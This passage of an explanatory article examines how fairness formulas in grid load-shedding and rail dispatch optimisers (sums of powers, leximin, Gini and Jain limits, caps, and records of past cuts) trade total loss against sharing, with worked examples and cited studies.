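If the optimiser squares each delay in minutes before adding them up, an hour's delay scores 3,600 and a 4-minute delay scores 16, so the hour counts as much as 225 of the short delays. In a plain sum it counts as much as 15. As the power rises above 2, the largest loss comes to dominate the total.

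Designers can also minimise the largest loss directly, by adding a ceiling T and telling the software to

minimise T, where Lᵢ ≤ T for every person i

Losses below the ceiling then have no effect on the score. If one person has to lose 20 minutes under every plan, a plan in which everybody loses 20 minutes scores as well as one in which nobody else loses any. Leximin avoids this problem by making the largest loss as small as possible, then making the second largest as small as possible without increasing the largest, and so on.

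Another option, between the sum and the ceiling, is the average loss of the worst-hit tenth. It equals the lowest value that the following expression can take as the threshold T varies:

T + [max(L₁ − T, 0) + … + max(Lₙ − T, 0)] ÷ (0.1 × n)

Here max(L₁ − T, 0) is the amount by which person 1's loss exceeds the threshold T, or zero if it does not. The software varies the plan and the threshold together, so nobody has to identify the worst-hit people in advance. Financial firms use the same formula for rare large losses and call it conditional value at risk. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) apply it to a grid to allow for uncertain demand, not to compare people.

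Two common rules work as constraints on a plain sum. A hard cap sets the most that anyone may lose, C:

Lᵢ ≤ C for every person i

A ratio limit compares two groups, such as two districts. If A and B are the groups' average losses and r is the largest ratio allowed, the plan must satisfy

A ≤ r × B and B ≤ r × A

Some models score the service people receive instead of what they lose. The usual formula is α-fairness, which Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, use for repairs after a storm. If yᵢ is the share of demand that customer i receives, the software maximises

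y₁^(1−α) ÷ (1−α) + … + yₙ^(1−α) ÷ (1−α)

or, when α is 1, the sum of the logarithms of the yᵢ. The number α sets how strongly the formula favours people with little service, since a small improvement is worth 1/y^α to someone who already has y. Compare a district that has power for 3 hours a day with one that has it for 12. When α is 1, an extra minute in the first district counts four times as much as in the second, and when α is 2 it counts sixteen times as much. When α is 0 the formula is a plain sum, and for very large values it looks only at the person with the least. The drawback, as Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024) point out in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, is that it is often unclear beforehand which α gives the balance an operator wants.

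### The ten trains under each formula

In the ten-train example, running the late train delays its 60 passengers by 20 minutes and 900 others by 4 minutes, while cancelling it delays only the 60, by an hour. The last column of the table shows how many people the late train would have to delay, at 4 minutes each, before the rule cancelled it.

| Rule | Late train runs | Late train cancelled | Choice | Cancels if the number held up exceeds |
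|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4,800 | 3,600 | Cancel | 600 |
| Weighted sum, late train's passengers count double | 6,000 | 7,200 | Run | 1,200 |
| Sum of squares | 38,400 | 216,000 | Run | 12,000 |
| Average of the worst-hit tenth | 14 | 37.5 | Run | 6,540 |
| Largest loss | 20 | 60 | Run | Never |
| Leximin | 20, then 4 | 60, then 0 | Run | Never |
| Plain sum with a 30-minute cap | 4,800 | Not allowed | Run | Never |

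The optimiser keeps the train running if delays are raised to a power above about 1.13, which gives long delays only slightly more weight. The choice of power matters much more when more people are held up. If the late train held up 5,000 people, the optimiser would cancel it when minimising a plain sum of delays, but not when minimising the sum of their squares.

The worst-hit tenth here is 96 people. If the train runs, they are the 60 passengers on it and 36 of the people behind, and their average loss is (60 × 20 + 36 × 4) ÷ 96 = 14 minutes. If the railway cancels the train, the group includes 36 people who lose nothing. If the railway also counted 10,000 passengers on another line who were not delayed, the worst-hit tenth would be 1,096 people and cancelling would score better, so the rule has to specify how many people to count.

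Rules under which small losses never outweigh a large one, however many there are, are the mathematical counterpart of comparing people one at a time. The other rules let small losses outweigh a large one, but the number needed varies widely. A regulator can ask for the information in the last column of the table without having to judge the formula.

The table has no row for a limit on the ratio between the two groups' losses because both plans may violate it. If the late train runs, its passengers lose five times as much as the others. If it does not run, the others lose nothing, so the plan would violate any ratio limit.

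### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the extra total loss that a rule brings, as a share of the lowest possible total:

(total loss under the rule − lowest possible total) ÷ lowest possible total

For the 30-minute cap this is (4,800 − 3,600) ÷ 3,600, or 33 per cent. The railway accepts 1,200 more passenger-minutes of delay so that nobody waits longer than 20 minutes. A cap of 25 or 55 minutes would give the same percentage, because the dispatcher has only two plans and either cap rules out the same one. A 15-minute cap rules out both plans, so the software returns no answer. A regulator that sets a cap has to specify what the controller should do when no plan meets it.

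Published figures for the price of fairness are not always comparable, because they can use different denominators. Mao and colleagues divide the extra power that a fair plan cuts by the power that the most efficient plan delivers. If demand is 500 MW, the smallest possible cut is 50 MW and a fair plan cuts 55 MW, the extra 5 MW is 10 per cent of the smallest cut but only about 1 per cent of the power delivered. An operator can therefore make a fairness rule look better or worse by choosing which figure to quote.

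An average also doesn't show who loses. In the ten-train example, the 900 people behind the late train lose 4 minutes each. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, a review of research on local grids, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that the network company usually bears the loss, through higher operating costs or less solar power on its lines. Customers with good connections also lose when they have to reduce their output so that those at the far end of the line can sell more.

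A regulator can also cap the total cost of a plan, then require the fairest plan within that cap. Mao and colleagues set the cap as a multiple of the lowest total cost. With a cap of 1.2 times the lowest, the dispatcher would still cancel the late train, because running it would raise the total to 1.33 times the lowest. A cap is easier to defend to the people who bear the extra cost, but it protects the few only when protecting them adds little to the total.

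### Like cases and unlike needs

All the unweighted formulas count a lost hour the same, whoever loses it. Mao and colleagues call this horizontal fairness, which means comparable service for everyone affected. Vertical fairness accounts for differences in need, so people who would be harmed more by an outage lose less service. Both aims are reasonable, but in a shortage they can require different cuts.

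Suppose two districts of equal size have to lose 12 hours of power between them in one day. Under horizontal fairness, each loses 6 hours. If the districts instead have vulnerability scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and the optimiser minimises the larger product of score and hours lost, the less vulnerable district loses 9 hours and the more vulnerable one loses 3, which makes the two products equal.

Mao and colleagues combine the two aims in two steps. The software first finds the horizontally fair plan. It then finds the plan that minimises the largest vulnerability-weighted loss while leaving every customer at least a fraction β of the service they had under the first plan. In the example, each district has power for 18 hours under the equal split. If β is 0.9, neither may have less than 16.2 hours, so the less vulnerable district loses 7.8 hours and the other loses 4.2. A regulator who raises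 β gives more weight to equal treatment, and when β is 1 the equal split cannot change.

The floor matters because it limits the damage from errors in the vulnerability scores, which are rough. The index that Mao and colleagues use combines facts about a neighbourhood's income, population and access to services. The formula treats an hour without power as three times as harmful at a score of 0.9 as at 0.3, but the scores do not show that this is true. A district that scored zero could lose power all day without affecting the objective.

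Vertical fairness can also be a matter of how people lose power. Zhang and Moura (2020), in *Stochastic Optimal Load Shedding with Heterogeneous Load Zones*, give each zone a cost of

c₁ × d × k + c₂ × d + c₃ × k

where k is the number of cuts, d is the length of each cut, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are set separately for each zone. Homes often prefer several short cuts to one long one, so they have a large c₂, which penalises length, and a small c₃, which penalises the number of cuts. A factory that takes hours to restart might need the opposite. Two zones can then lose the same number of hours in different ways, and each can lose less of what it values.

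### What sharing cost on test grids

Researchers usually test these rules on standard model networks, in which a bus is a point where power lines meet and customers draw their supply. Fair sharing had almost no downside in one such test. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, doubled demand on a 14-bus network and then removed its largest generator. The remaining generators could supply only 440 MW of the 518 MW customers wanted, so the operator had to cut at least 78 MW.

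With no rule about sharing, the software took most of the cut from three buses and disconnected nearly all of the demand at one of them, bus 14. More power is lost on the way to some buses than to others, and the lines limit where power can go, so the same cut helps more at some buses than at others. Fang and colleagues then limited the Gini coefficient of the cuts, a measure economists use for income inequality. If sᵢ is the percentage of demand cut at bus i, the coefficient is the sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all i and j, divided by 2n(n − 1) times the average sᵢ, where n is the number of buses. It is 0 when every bus loses the same percentage and 1 when a single bus takes the whole cut.

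Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.05 made the software spread the cut across most of the buses. The total cut rose by 1.03 MW and the total cost by 1.27 per cent. In the model, each megawatt-hour that customers went without cost $500,000, so almost all of the cost came from the cuts. The price of fairness was therefore also about 1.3 per cent.

That test was a favourable case, because when a grid is short of generation, cutting a megawatt in one place helps about as much as cutting a megawatt in another. Broken lines are different, because a customer whose lines are gone stays off whatever happens to everyone else. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, took a 14-bus network, removed five lines at a time, and kept the 9,765 combinations that forced some customers off.

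Sundar and colleagues first tried weights, giving two customers twice the weight of the others. The software moved cuts from those two to customers with lower weights, but the cuts were no more evenly spread. The average Gini coefficient was 0.86 without the weights and 0.85 with them. To share the cuts they added a constraint, which they call ε-fairness:

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ

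where dᵢ is the number of megawatts that customer i loses, n is the number of customers, and ε is the required degree of fairness. When ε is 0 the constraint has no effect, and when it is 1 everyone must lose the same number of megawatts. Sundar and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that this is the same as setting a minimum for Jain's index, an older measure from communication networks:

J = (d₁ + … + dₙ)² ÷ [n × (d₁² + … + dₙ²)]

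Jain's index is 1 when all the cuts are equal and 1/n when one customer bears them all. With 11 customers, setting ε at 0.5 requires an index of at least 0.42, and setting it at 0.9 requires 0.87. Exactly equal cuts were impossible in 9,131 of the 9,765 cases. Setting ε at 0.5 was always possible, but in the worst case it raised the total cut by 142 per cent. Setting it at 0.9 was impossible in 1,715 cases, and the largest increase in the total cut was 402 per cent. The 2024 paper reports a maximum efficiency loss of about 4 per cent at 0.9 on what seems to be the same test. By that paper's formula, an increase of 402 per cent would be a loss of 80 per cent, so the 4 per cent is probably the earlier ratio of 4.02 mislabelled as a percentage.

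Raising ε in a constraint of this kind leaves the software fewer plans to choose from, so the total loss can only stay the same or grow. An operator can start with a moderate value and adjust it until the increase is acceptable. The effect of raising a power is less predictable. When Sundar and colleagues did so step by step, the price of fairness did not rise steadily in 5,166 of the 9,765 cases.

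The highest prices reported for powers, 4.38 for squares and 7,280 for a power of 10, look like numerical errors. The second would mean a total cut thousands of times the minimum. With n customers, the total cut is never more than √n times the square root of the sum of squares, and the plan that minimises squares has a sum of squares no larger than that of the plan with the smallest total. So with 11 customers, squaring can multiply the total cut by at most √11, or 3.3, which is a price of 2.3 because the price counts only the cut above the minimum. The same argument gives a limit of about 7.6 for a power of 10. The likely cause is rounding. A cut of 0.03 MW raised to the tenth power is about 0.0000000000000006, which software can treat as zero, so it can add many such cuts without raising the sum it minimises. A designer who wants long losses to count for more should use a low power.

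Much of the cost of a fairness rule depends on the network. In tests on a 33-bus network over 24 hours, Mao and colleagues found that an area cut off by broken lines got better service only if crews repaired its connection sooner. Among areas already connected, the software could give more power to vulnerable customers without changing the repair schedule. Some plans that favoured vulnerable customers cost less than the horizontally fair plan they started from, while still serving the worst-served bus as well as possible. The vulnerability scores were invented for the test, so the results illustrate the method but can't be used to estimate a real city's savings.

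### How a fairness rule goes wrong

A plan can improve a measure of inequality by making the better-off lose more, because such measures compare people's losses with each other. The table adds a third plan to the ten-train example. In this plan, the late train runs, and the dispatcher holds the nine trains behind it until they are 20 minutes late too.

| | Late train runs | Late train cancelled | Late train runs and all others wait 20 minutes |
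|---|---|---|---|
| Total passenger-minutes | 4,800 | 3,600 | 19,200 |
| Jain's index (1 is equal) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient (0 is equal) | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Shortest delay divided by longest (1 is equal) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Longest delay | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |

All three inequality measures, which are among those de Carvalho and colleagues compare, give the third plan a perfect score, although it helps nobody and makes 900 people 16 minutes later. The longest delay is the same in the first and third plans, and only total delay and leximin rank the first higher.

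A ratio limit can have the same effect. If the railway forbids any group from losing more than three times as much as another, the dispatcher can comply by running the late train and holding the others until they are 6 minutes 40 seconds late. Total delay rises to 7,200 passenger-minutes, double the lowest possible, and the late train's passengers arrive no sooner. Some of the large increases in total losses in the tests on damaged grids may have the same cause. If broken lines leave one customer without power, the software can make the cuts more equal only by cutting power to others.

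Fang and colleagues' limit has a related weakness. It divides the gaps between buses by the average cut, so larger cuts everywhere allow wider gaps. Their model discourages this with a large penalty for every extra megawatt cut, and no controller should use this kind of fairness limit without one. A regulator can also ask the operator to solve the problem again, this time minimising the total cut while ensuring that nobody loses more than in the first solution. If the second solution is much better for some people, the limit was making them worse off without helping anyone else.

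Equal percentage cuts can also be unfair because households at the same bus can lose different amounts of power. Zhou and colleagues cap the share of demand that an operator may cut at each bus at 40 per cent. A customer who can turn down the heating may be able to bear a 40 per cent cut. But a utility usually delivers the cut by switching off whole feeders, so two homes in five can have no power while their neighbours have all of theirs. The cap then limits the total cut at the bus but not any household's loss. If the loss that matters is hours without heating, the formula has to use hours for each household or feeder.

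Zhou and colleagues also limit how far the cuts depend on local characteristics, using figures for disability, language, minority status, transport and housing type. Their constraint for each characteristic is

s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ ≤ ε

where sᵢ is the share of demand cut at bus i, vᵢ is the level of the characteristic there on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small number. They intend this to make the cuts independent of the characteristic. Since neither s nor v can be negative, however, the sum is zero only if the places with that characteristic lose no power at all. Even a cut of 10 per cent at every bus, which does not depend on anybody's circumstances, gives a positive sum. The formula works more like a budget for cuts to those places. That may be a good rule, but it is a rule about need and not about equal treatment. A regulator who wants independence could have the designers subtract the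 average from each v, so that an equal cut everywhere gives zero.

A strict limit can also reduce service. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, study a virtual power plant, a company that pays households for energy from their batteries and sells the total to the grid. Their first rule is meant to share the payments more widely by limiting the gap between the largest and smallest amounts that households supply. When some households have little to offer, the company can meet the limit only by buying less from the others, and the simplest way to make supply exactly equal is to buy nothing from anyone.

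Chen and Xu repair this by letting the limit stretch. The rule becomes

largest supply − smallest supply ≤ limit + s

where s is an extra allowance that carries a penalty in the objective. A second constraint requires the company to buy as much in total as it would have bought without any fairness rule. They tested both versions in simulations based on 257 Norwegian households. The flexible version left the total inequality almost unchanged and gave the company a much higher profit than the strict one. The profit figures rest on market prices multiplied by about 40 to match what such companies pay, but the case for the allowance does not depend on them.

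A controller that cuts service can also be allowed to exceed a limit at a penalty. A strict 15-minute cap rules out both plans for the ten trains, since running the late train exceeds it by 5 minutes and cancelling the train exceeds it by 45. If the dispatcher may exceed the cap at a penalty, any penalty above 30 passenger-minutes per minute of excess makes the software run the train. On a grid, the number of megawatts to cut would stay a hard constraint, because missing it could bring down the network. Only the sharing rule could be broken at a penalty, and the log would record the size of each breach.

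### When the fairest plan takes too long to find

A rule is useful only if the software can apply it in time. Zhang and Moura penalise differences in cost within and between industrial, commercial and residential zones. Their faster method planned cuts for 1,000 zones within 35 seconds without those penalties, but with them the quickest method took about five minutes for 15 zones and nine hours for 30. Nine hours might be acceptable for a plan that a utility prepares weeks ahead, but not during an emergency.

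The limits in Zhou and colleagues' model are much easier to handle, but an ordinary solver still took about six seconds on a 73-bus network. They cut this to 0.0003 seconds by predicting which constraints the best plan would meet exactly. The software can then ignore the other constraints and find the plan by solving a set of simple equations. A neural network trained on 2,500 solved cases made the prediction, and was right 99.46 per cent of the time for the constraints that varied. The cases differed only in demand at two of the 73 buses, so a real emergency could easily fall outside them. A wrong prediction could also drop a fairness limit from the equations. Before acting, the controller should check its plan against every limit, which is quick, and use a plan prepared in advance if the check fails.

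Some rules are hard to compute even in principle. In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025) consider households that each need a fixed amount of power and get no benefit from less. The aim is to connect the worst-served household for as much of the day as possible. They prove that even deciding whether every household can have power half the time is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of households grows.

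Suppose a utility can supply 10 kW and four households need 8, 6, 4 and 2 kW. It can connect the households needing 8 and 2 for half the day and those needing 6 and 4 for the other half. If the households instead need 9, 5, 4 and 2 kW, the total is the same but no group adds up to exactly 10, so at least one household must get power for less than half the day. Telling these cases apart means searching for a group that uses exactly half of the total demand, and the number of possible groups doubles with each extra household.

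Hartman and colleagues therefore settle for an answer close to the best. An operator chooses a margin, such as 1 per cent, and the algorithm returns a division that is at least as good, by the leximin comparison, as any other division with everyone's hours reduced by 1 per cent. It gives households different weights, repeatedly looks for the most valuable group that the supply can cover, and then works out how long to connect each group. The running time grows manageably as the number of households rises or the margin shrinks. The method applies to tree-shaped networks, which have only one route from the power station to each household. It also assumes that only the total hours of connection matter, though an hour of heating at night may be worth more than one at noon. The paper contains proofs but no test on a real or model grid.

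The shape of the network can make even the fairest plan unequal. In an example from the paper, three households need 2 kW each and the supply is 4 kW. The line to household 2 passes through household 1, so household 1 must have power whenever household 2 does. The leximin division gives households 2 and 3 half the day each and household 1 the whole day. A rule of equal hours would disconnect household 1 for half the day without giving either of the others more time.

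## Sharing repeated cuts over time

A utility can follow a fair rule in every shortage and still disconnect the same homes each time. The optimiser scores each event separately, so a controller that keeps no record of past cuts makes the same choice whenever the costs are the same. The feeder that costs least to disconnect this week will usually cost least next week, and the emptiest evening train tends to be the emptiest every evening.

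### Ten shortages, ten feeders

Suppose a utility has ten feeders of equal size and faces ten shortages in a winter. Each shortage lasts four hours and requires the utility to disconnect one feeder. Disconnecting feeder A causes 100 units of loss, perhaps because it serves fewer shops, and disconnecting any other feeder causes 110.

A controller that minimises the cost of each event disconnects feeder A all ten times, at a total cost of 1,000 units. A's residents lose power for 40 hours and nobody else loses any. If the ten feeders take turns, each is off for 4 hours and the total cost is 100 + 9 × 110 = 1,090 units, 9 per cent more.

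Applying a fairness formula to each event separately would not help. Whichever feeder the utility picks, one feeder loses four hours of service and nine lose none, so the ten choices tie under the Gini coefficient, the sum of squares and leximin. The controller then breaks the tie by cost and picks feeder A.

Zahedi and Freeman's *Credit Fairness* (2026) shows the same problem in shared computing. In its example, three users each put one unit, such as a computer, into a pool in each of three rounds. Two of them want two units every round. The third wants none in the first two rounds and six in the last. A rule that divides each round's supply as equally as possible, ignoring earlier rounds, gives the first two users 4 units each in total and the third user 1. Under Zahedi and Freeman's rules, a user who lends units earns credits and can reclaim the units later, so the third user gets the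 whole pool in the last round and all three end with 3 units.

### Adding a memory

A grid controller can keep a similar ledger of past losses. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, update a running record for each place after every day:

new record = η × old record + latest loss

The number η, between 0 and 1, is a forgetting factor. If it is 1, old losses never fade, and if it is 0, only the latest loss counts. The controller then needs a way to use the record. The simplest is to disconnect the feeder with the lowest value of

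cost + λ × record

where λ is the number of cost units that each recorded hour adds. The table applies this to the ten feeders. Old losses fade only in the last row.

| Rule for choosing a feeder | Hours off for feeder A | Feeders never disconnected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost each time (λ = 0) | 40 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Each recorded hour adds 1 unit | 12 | 2 | 1,070 |
| Each recorded hour adds 3 units | 4 | 0 | 1,090 |
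| Each recorded hour adds 3 units, the record fades by a tenth each day, and the shortages are a week apart | 28 | 6 | 1,030 |

In the second row, each cut raises A's score, from 100 to 104, 108 and 112, so the utility cuts other feeders starting with the fourth shortage. In the third row, a single cut raises A's score to 112, which is enough for full rotation.

The last row uses Kody and colleagues' forgetting factor of 0.9 a day, which works well over the ten consecutive days of shut-offs they studied. With a week between shortages, A's four hours off count as about two by the next one. Those two hours add only 6 units to A's score, so A still has the lowest score and the utility disconnects it in seven of the ten shortages. If the record faded by a tenth at each shortage instead of each day, A would be off for 8 hours. A regulator therefore needs to know how often shortages occur to judge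 a forgetting factor.

A record that never fades also causes a problem when a new feeder is added. The feeder starts with no past losses, so the controller would disconnect it first until it caught up with feeders that have been in service for years. Starting it with the average of the other feeders' losses avoids this.

### What the record counts

Many utilities already keep track of past cuts with a simple queue. Southern California Edison (SCE) sorts its circuits into groups of about 100 MW and disconnects each for about an hour. According to SCE's *Rotating Outage*, a group that has lost power moves to the bottom of the list. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) divides each local network into 18 blocks, which take three-hour turns. If block K was the last to lose power in one emergency, the next starts with block L. According to *Rotating outages* by PG&E, the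 main utility in northern California, a block whose turn passes without a cut stays first in line for the next time slot.

In a queue, an outage counts as a full turn however short it is. On 14 August 2020, four of SCE's groups lost power for just over an hour each. The next evening, two other groups lost power for eight minutes. All six groups moved to the bottom of the list.

Wind farms sometimes take turns under a rule that keeps each generator at the front of the queue until it has given up its full quota. *Game-theoretic modeling of curtailment rules and network investments with distributed generation* (2019) describes three wind generators of 7, 2 and 3 MW on a line that is too weak for all of them, so 6 MW has to be cut. The first generator gives up 6 MW and stays at the front of the queue because 1 MW of its quota is left. The next time 6 MW has to be cut, it gives up that 1 MW first,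 and the other two give up 5 MW between them. If SCE used the same rule, a group whose one-hour outage ended after eight minutes would be cut first next time, for the remaining 52 minutes.

The unit used to record past cuts also affects who is protected from later ones. Kody and colleagues record the megawatt-hours lost at each point on the network. A village that uses 5 MW and loses power for a whole day adds 120 MWh to its record. A city that uses 500 MW and loses a tenth of it that day adds 1,200 MWh, so the controller would protect the city more next time, even though the villagers had no power at all. If the record instead counted hours without power per household, the controller would protect the village more.

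Equal totals at the end of a season can also hide a long period of inequality. Suppose two feeders share ten four-hour cuts. If they alternate, their totals never differ by more than 4 hours. If one takes the first five cuts and the other the next five, the gap grows to 20 hours before it closes. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) proposes adding up the worst gap after every round. For the two feeders, that gives 20 if they alternate and 100 if one takes its five cuts first.

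On a railway, the record should track passengers rather than trains. If a dispatcher cancels the 18:10 on Monday and the 18:40 on Tuesday, neither train is cancelled twice. But if those are the only two evening trains that stop at a small station, its passengers lose a train on both days. A record for each station would show the repeated loss.

Records can also give people a reason to misreport their needs. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can honour credits, waste nothing, treat users alike whoever they are, and ensure that nobody gains by misreporting. This matters little for ordinary feeders, because the utility meters their demand, but it matters more where large customers declare how much of their load is essential.

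### Wildfire shut-offs

In dry, windy weather, utilities in California and elsewhere switch off power lines that might start a fire. According to Kody and colleagues, utilities typically switch off every line whose risk exceeds a set threshold. Because the risk depends largely on vegetation, wind and the condition of the line, the same communities can lose power repeatedly in one season. California's *SB 533* (2021) requires utilities to identify the circuits they frequently switch off in their wildfire plans, and PG&E's plan for 2026 to 2028 includes a table of them. Listing these circuits does not itself reduce how often they are switched off.

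Kody and colleagues point out that many different combinations of lines may lower the total fire risk by about the same amount while cutting off different places. Their software uses this freedom by solving each day's problem twice. It first chooses lines to switch off by weighing fire risk against lost power. It then chooses again, with the fire risk at most 5 per cent above the first answer, and minimises

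β × (share of total demand lost) + (1 − β) × (unfairness)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. They tried three measures of unfairness. One is the largest running total at any place, and another is the gap between the largest and smallest totals. The remaining one multiplies each place's new loss by its record, so a megawatt-hour cut from a place with a record of 300 counts three times as much as one cut from a place with a record of 100.

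The test used a model network of 73 buses and 120 lines, mapped onto southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. The fire forecasts and demand data covered 13 to 22 June 2021. With β at 0.75, multiplying losses by the record distributed them much more evenly over the ten days. Customers lost 1 per cent more power in total, and fire risk rose by 0.3 per cent.

Minimising the gap worked poorly. With β at 0.25, losses were nearly equal, but the total was 30 per cent higher than with no fairness term. Kody and colleagues suspect that the software cut power unnecessarily in some places to bring their losses closer to those of the worst-hit. A single-event formula can also cause this kind of levelling down. At some settings, customers lost more than 40 per cent of all the power they wanted. Small changes in β sometimes changed the results sharply, probably in part because the software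 plans only one day ahead.

Sharing the cuts added little to the total loss in this test partly because the network has 99 generators and many alternative routes. A real town at the end of a single line through dry forest has no other route, so a record of past cuts cannot keep its power on when that line is off. In *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation*, Zhou, Zamzam and Bernstein (2024) let the operator rearrange the network's connections during a shut-off and limit how unevenly the losses fall on individual blocks. This could shorten outages in a town that has its own generator or battery.

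*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) studies local grids with too much renewable power for their lines. It uses a running total to stop the software from repeatedly cutting the output of the same remote sites. This rule raised the energy wasted in a day from 2.11 to 5.77 MWh. Cutting output at a remote site relieves the lines more than the same cut elsewhere, so sharing the cuts meant cutting more output in total.

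### Taking turns house by house

A utility that can disconnect single homes can rotate cuts much more finely. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries*, simulated this for Nigeria, where power stations cannot meet demand. No household data existed for Nigeria, so they used 13 weeks of summer data from 372 homes in Austin, Texas, and kept only appliances common in Nigerian homes.

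Oluwasuji and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which homes to disconnect in each hour of shortage. One sorts homes at random into groups that each use enough power to cover the shortage, then disconnects the group with the fewest past disconnections in total. The other three never disconnect a home again until every other home has had its turn. Within each round, one of these starts with the largest users, another picks homes at random, and the third starts with the homes that would suffer the least discomfort. The researchers estimated discomfort by comparing how much power a home normally uses in that hour with how much it uses in other hours.

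| Rule | Most disconnections for one home | Gap between most and fewest | Total disconnections | Total discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 317 | 180 | 78,159 | 49,048 |
| Turns, largest users first | 202 | 1 | 74,857 | 48,830 |
| Turns, random order | 233 | 1 | 86,307 | 53,073 |
| Turns, least discomfort first | 257 | 1 | 95,538 | 52,803 |

The group rule also uses a record of past disconnections, but it adds them up across everyone in a group. A home that has been disconnected many times can therefore lose power again because its neighbours in the group were disconnected only a few times. Utilities that keep records by feeder or block have the same problem whenever they redraw the boundaries.

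Disconnecting the homes that would suffer least caused the least discomfort per disconnection but more total discomfort than disconnecting the largest users first. Homes that would hardly notice a cut are using little power, so the utility has to disconnect more of them to save the same amount. This result depends on how Oluwasuji and colleagues measured discomfort. They compared each home only with itself, so a peak hour counts the same in a home with an oxygen machine as in one with a television.

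### Repairs after a storm

After a storm, a utility must divide repair crews as well as power among its users. In the 33-bus test by Mao and colleagues, a storm has broken six lines, the utility has ten repair workers, and three of the network's seven areas start without power. The cheapest plan first repairs the lines that restore the most demand, which leaves one small area with no generator waiting 17 hours. A plan that serves the worst-off area as well as possible repairs that area's line sooner and cuts the wait to 10 hours.

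Mao and colleagues prove that the network limits how fair any plan can be. If a place cannot receive power before hour τ of a 24-hour period, the share of its demand that the utility can serve over the period is at most

(24 − τ + 1) ÷ 24

The limit is 7/24 for a 17-hour blackout, where τ is 18, and 14/24 for a 10-hour blackout. Only faster repairs or a local source of power, such as a battery, can raise it.

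| Plan | Extra cost | Service to the worst-served place, in hours out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | – | 7 |
| Fairness formula, with total cost capped at 1.25 times the lowest | 9% | 10 |
| Best possible service for the worst-served place | 52% | 14 |

Raising the cap to 1.5 times the lowest cost did not change the middle row. About a sixth of the extra spending therefore buys three of the seven extra hours, and a regulator might reasonably spend no more than that.

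These formulas count only total service over the day, so an unbroken ten-hour blackout scores the same as ten separate hours without power. They also score each storm separately. A small place at the end of a line is likely to come last after every storm, because repairing its line restores the least demand. If the utility carried each place's outage record over from one storm to the next, that place would move up the repair list.

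A utility can also balance waiting times by adjusting the area each repair centre covers. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), neighbouring centres exchange information and adjust the boundaries of their areas until the division is fair. No central computer has to solve the whole problem, which is useful when a storm has damaged communications.

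### When equal turns are unfair

A four-hour power cut can be a nuisance in one home and a danger in another. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) cites research showing that wildfire shut-offs fall unequally on people with medical needs and on low-income households.

A record can allow for need by counting some hours more than others. Suppose an hour without power does twice as much harm on one of the ten feeders as on the rest, because many of its residents are elderly. If each of its hours counts double, that feeder gets half as many turns as the others. Over 38 four-hour cuts, it is off for 8 hours and the others for 16 hours each. With equal turns, every feeder would be off for 15.2 hours, so the weighting spares that feeder 7.2 hours and adds 0.8 hours to each of the other nine.

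Exempting feeders from rotating outages works when few need protection. California's regulator, the CPUC, lists equitable distribution of the burden first among its principles for these outages. When it considered exempting hot areas, the CPUC objected that customers in milder areas would have to bear nearly all the cuts. The exemption would also reward people who already used more electricity, and it would be hard to say which areas were hot. Southern California Edison had reported that 85 per cent of its territory had reached 100°F (38°C) at some time in the previous decade.

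Utilities weigh temperature informally. During the August 2020 outages, a PG&E spokesperson told CBS News that the company considered which areas were cooler, looked for blocks that added up to the right size, and tried not to disconnect Friday's customers again on Saturday (*PG&E States It Takes Factors Into Account To Minimize Impact*). Those aims can conflict, and without a formula nobody outside the company can tell which one determined a particular cut.

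Unequal turns can also reflect money more than need. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (Maqsood, Zhang and Corzine, 2018) compares simple rotation with an optimised plan for 30 zones over 30 days. Cutting power to each zone for an hour in turn cost 465,640 units, 29 per cent more than the optimised plan's 360,210. But in the model, an hour lost in a commercial zone costs roughly five times as much as one lost in a residential zone, so part of the saving comes from shifting cuts from shops to homes.

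Their fairness limit restricts only the difference in cost between each zone and the next one on the list, so homes listed near the commercial zones had far fewer outages than homes listed near the industrial ones. A limit on differences between users should apply across all of them, or at least across all those in similar circumstances.

Maqsood and colleagues use Lahore, Pakistan, as their real example. The utility there had sorted more than 1,500 feeders into categories that had their power cut for 2 to 6 hours a day. The schedule refers to losses, a measure that includes theft and unpaid bills. Maqsood and colleagues found no standard for sorting the feeders, which the utility and local government decided themselves.

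A long cut can be unsafe even when the record of past cuts is good, so the controller needs a separate limit on how long each cut can last.

### When a cut is too large to rotate

If a shortage requires nine of the 18 British blocks to be off at any time, each block loses power for half the day. Swapping one set of nine blocks for the other can take up to an hour of each three-hour turn, because operators have to stagger the switching to avoid sudden swings in demand. In deeper shortages, blocks have less time with power between cuts, until rotation stops, as it did in Austin in 2021. The British code accepts that equal sharing may not be possible in a severe shortage.

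Sudden failures leave no time for a rota. The British code excludes them, and even the industry's faster procedure for rotating cuts needs at least eight hours' warning. Automatic relays disconnect the same feeders every time unless somebody changes their settings. A utility can still record those cuts, put the affected feeders last in the next planned rotation, and shift some of the automatic disconnection to feeders that have lost less.

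## Checking that the rule holds in practice

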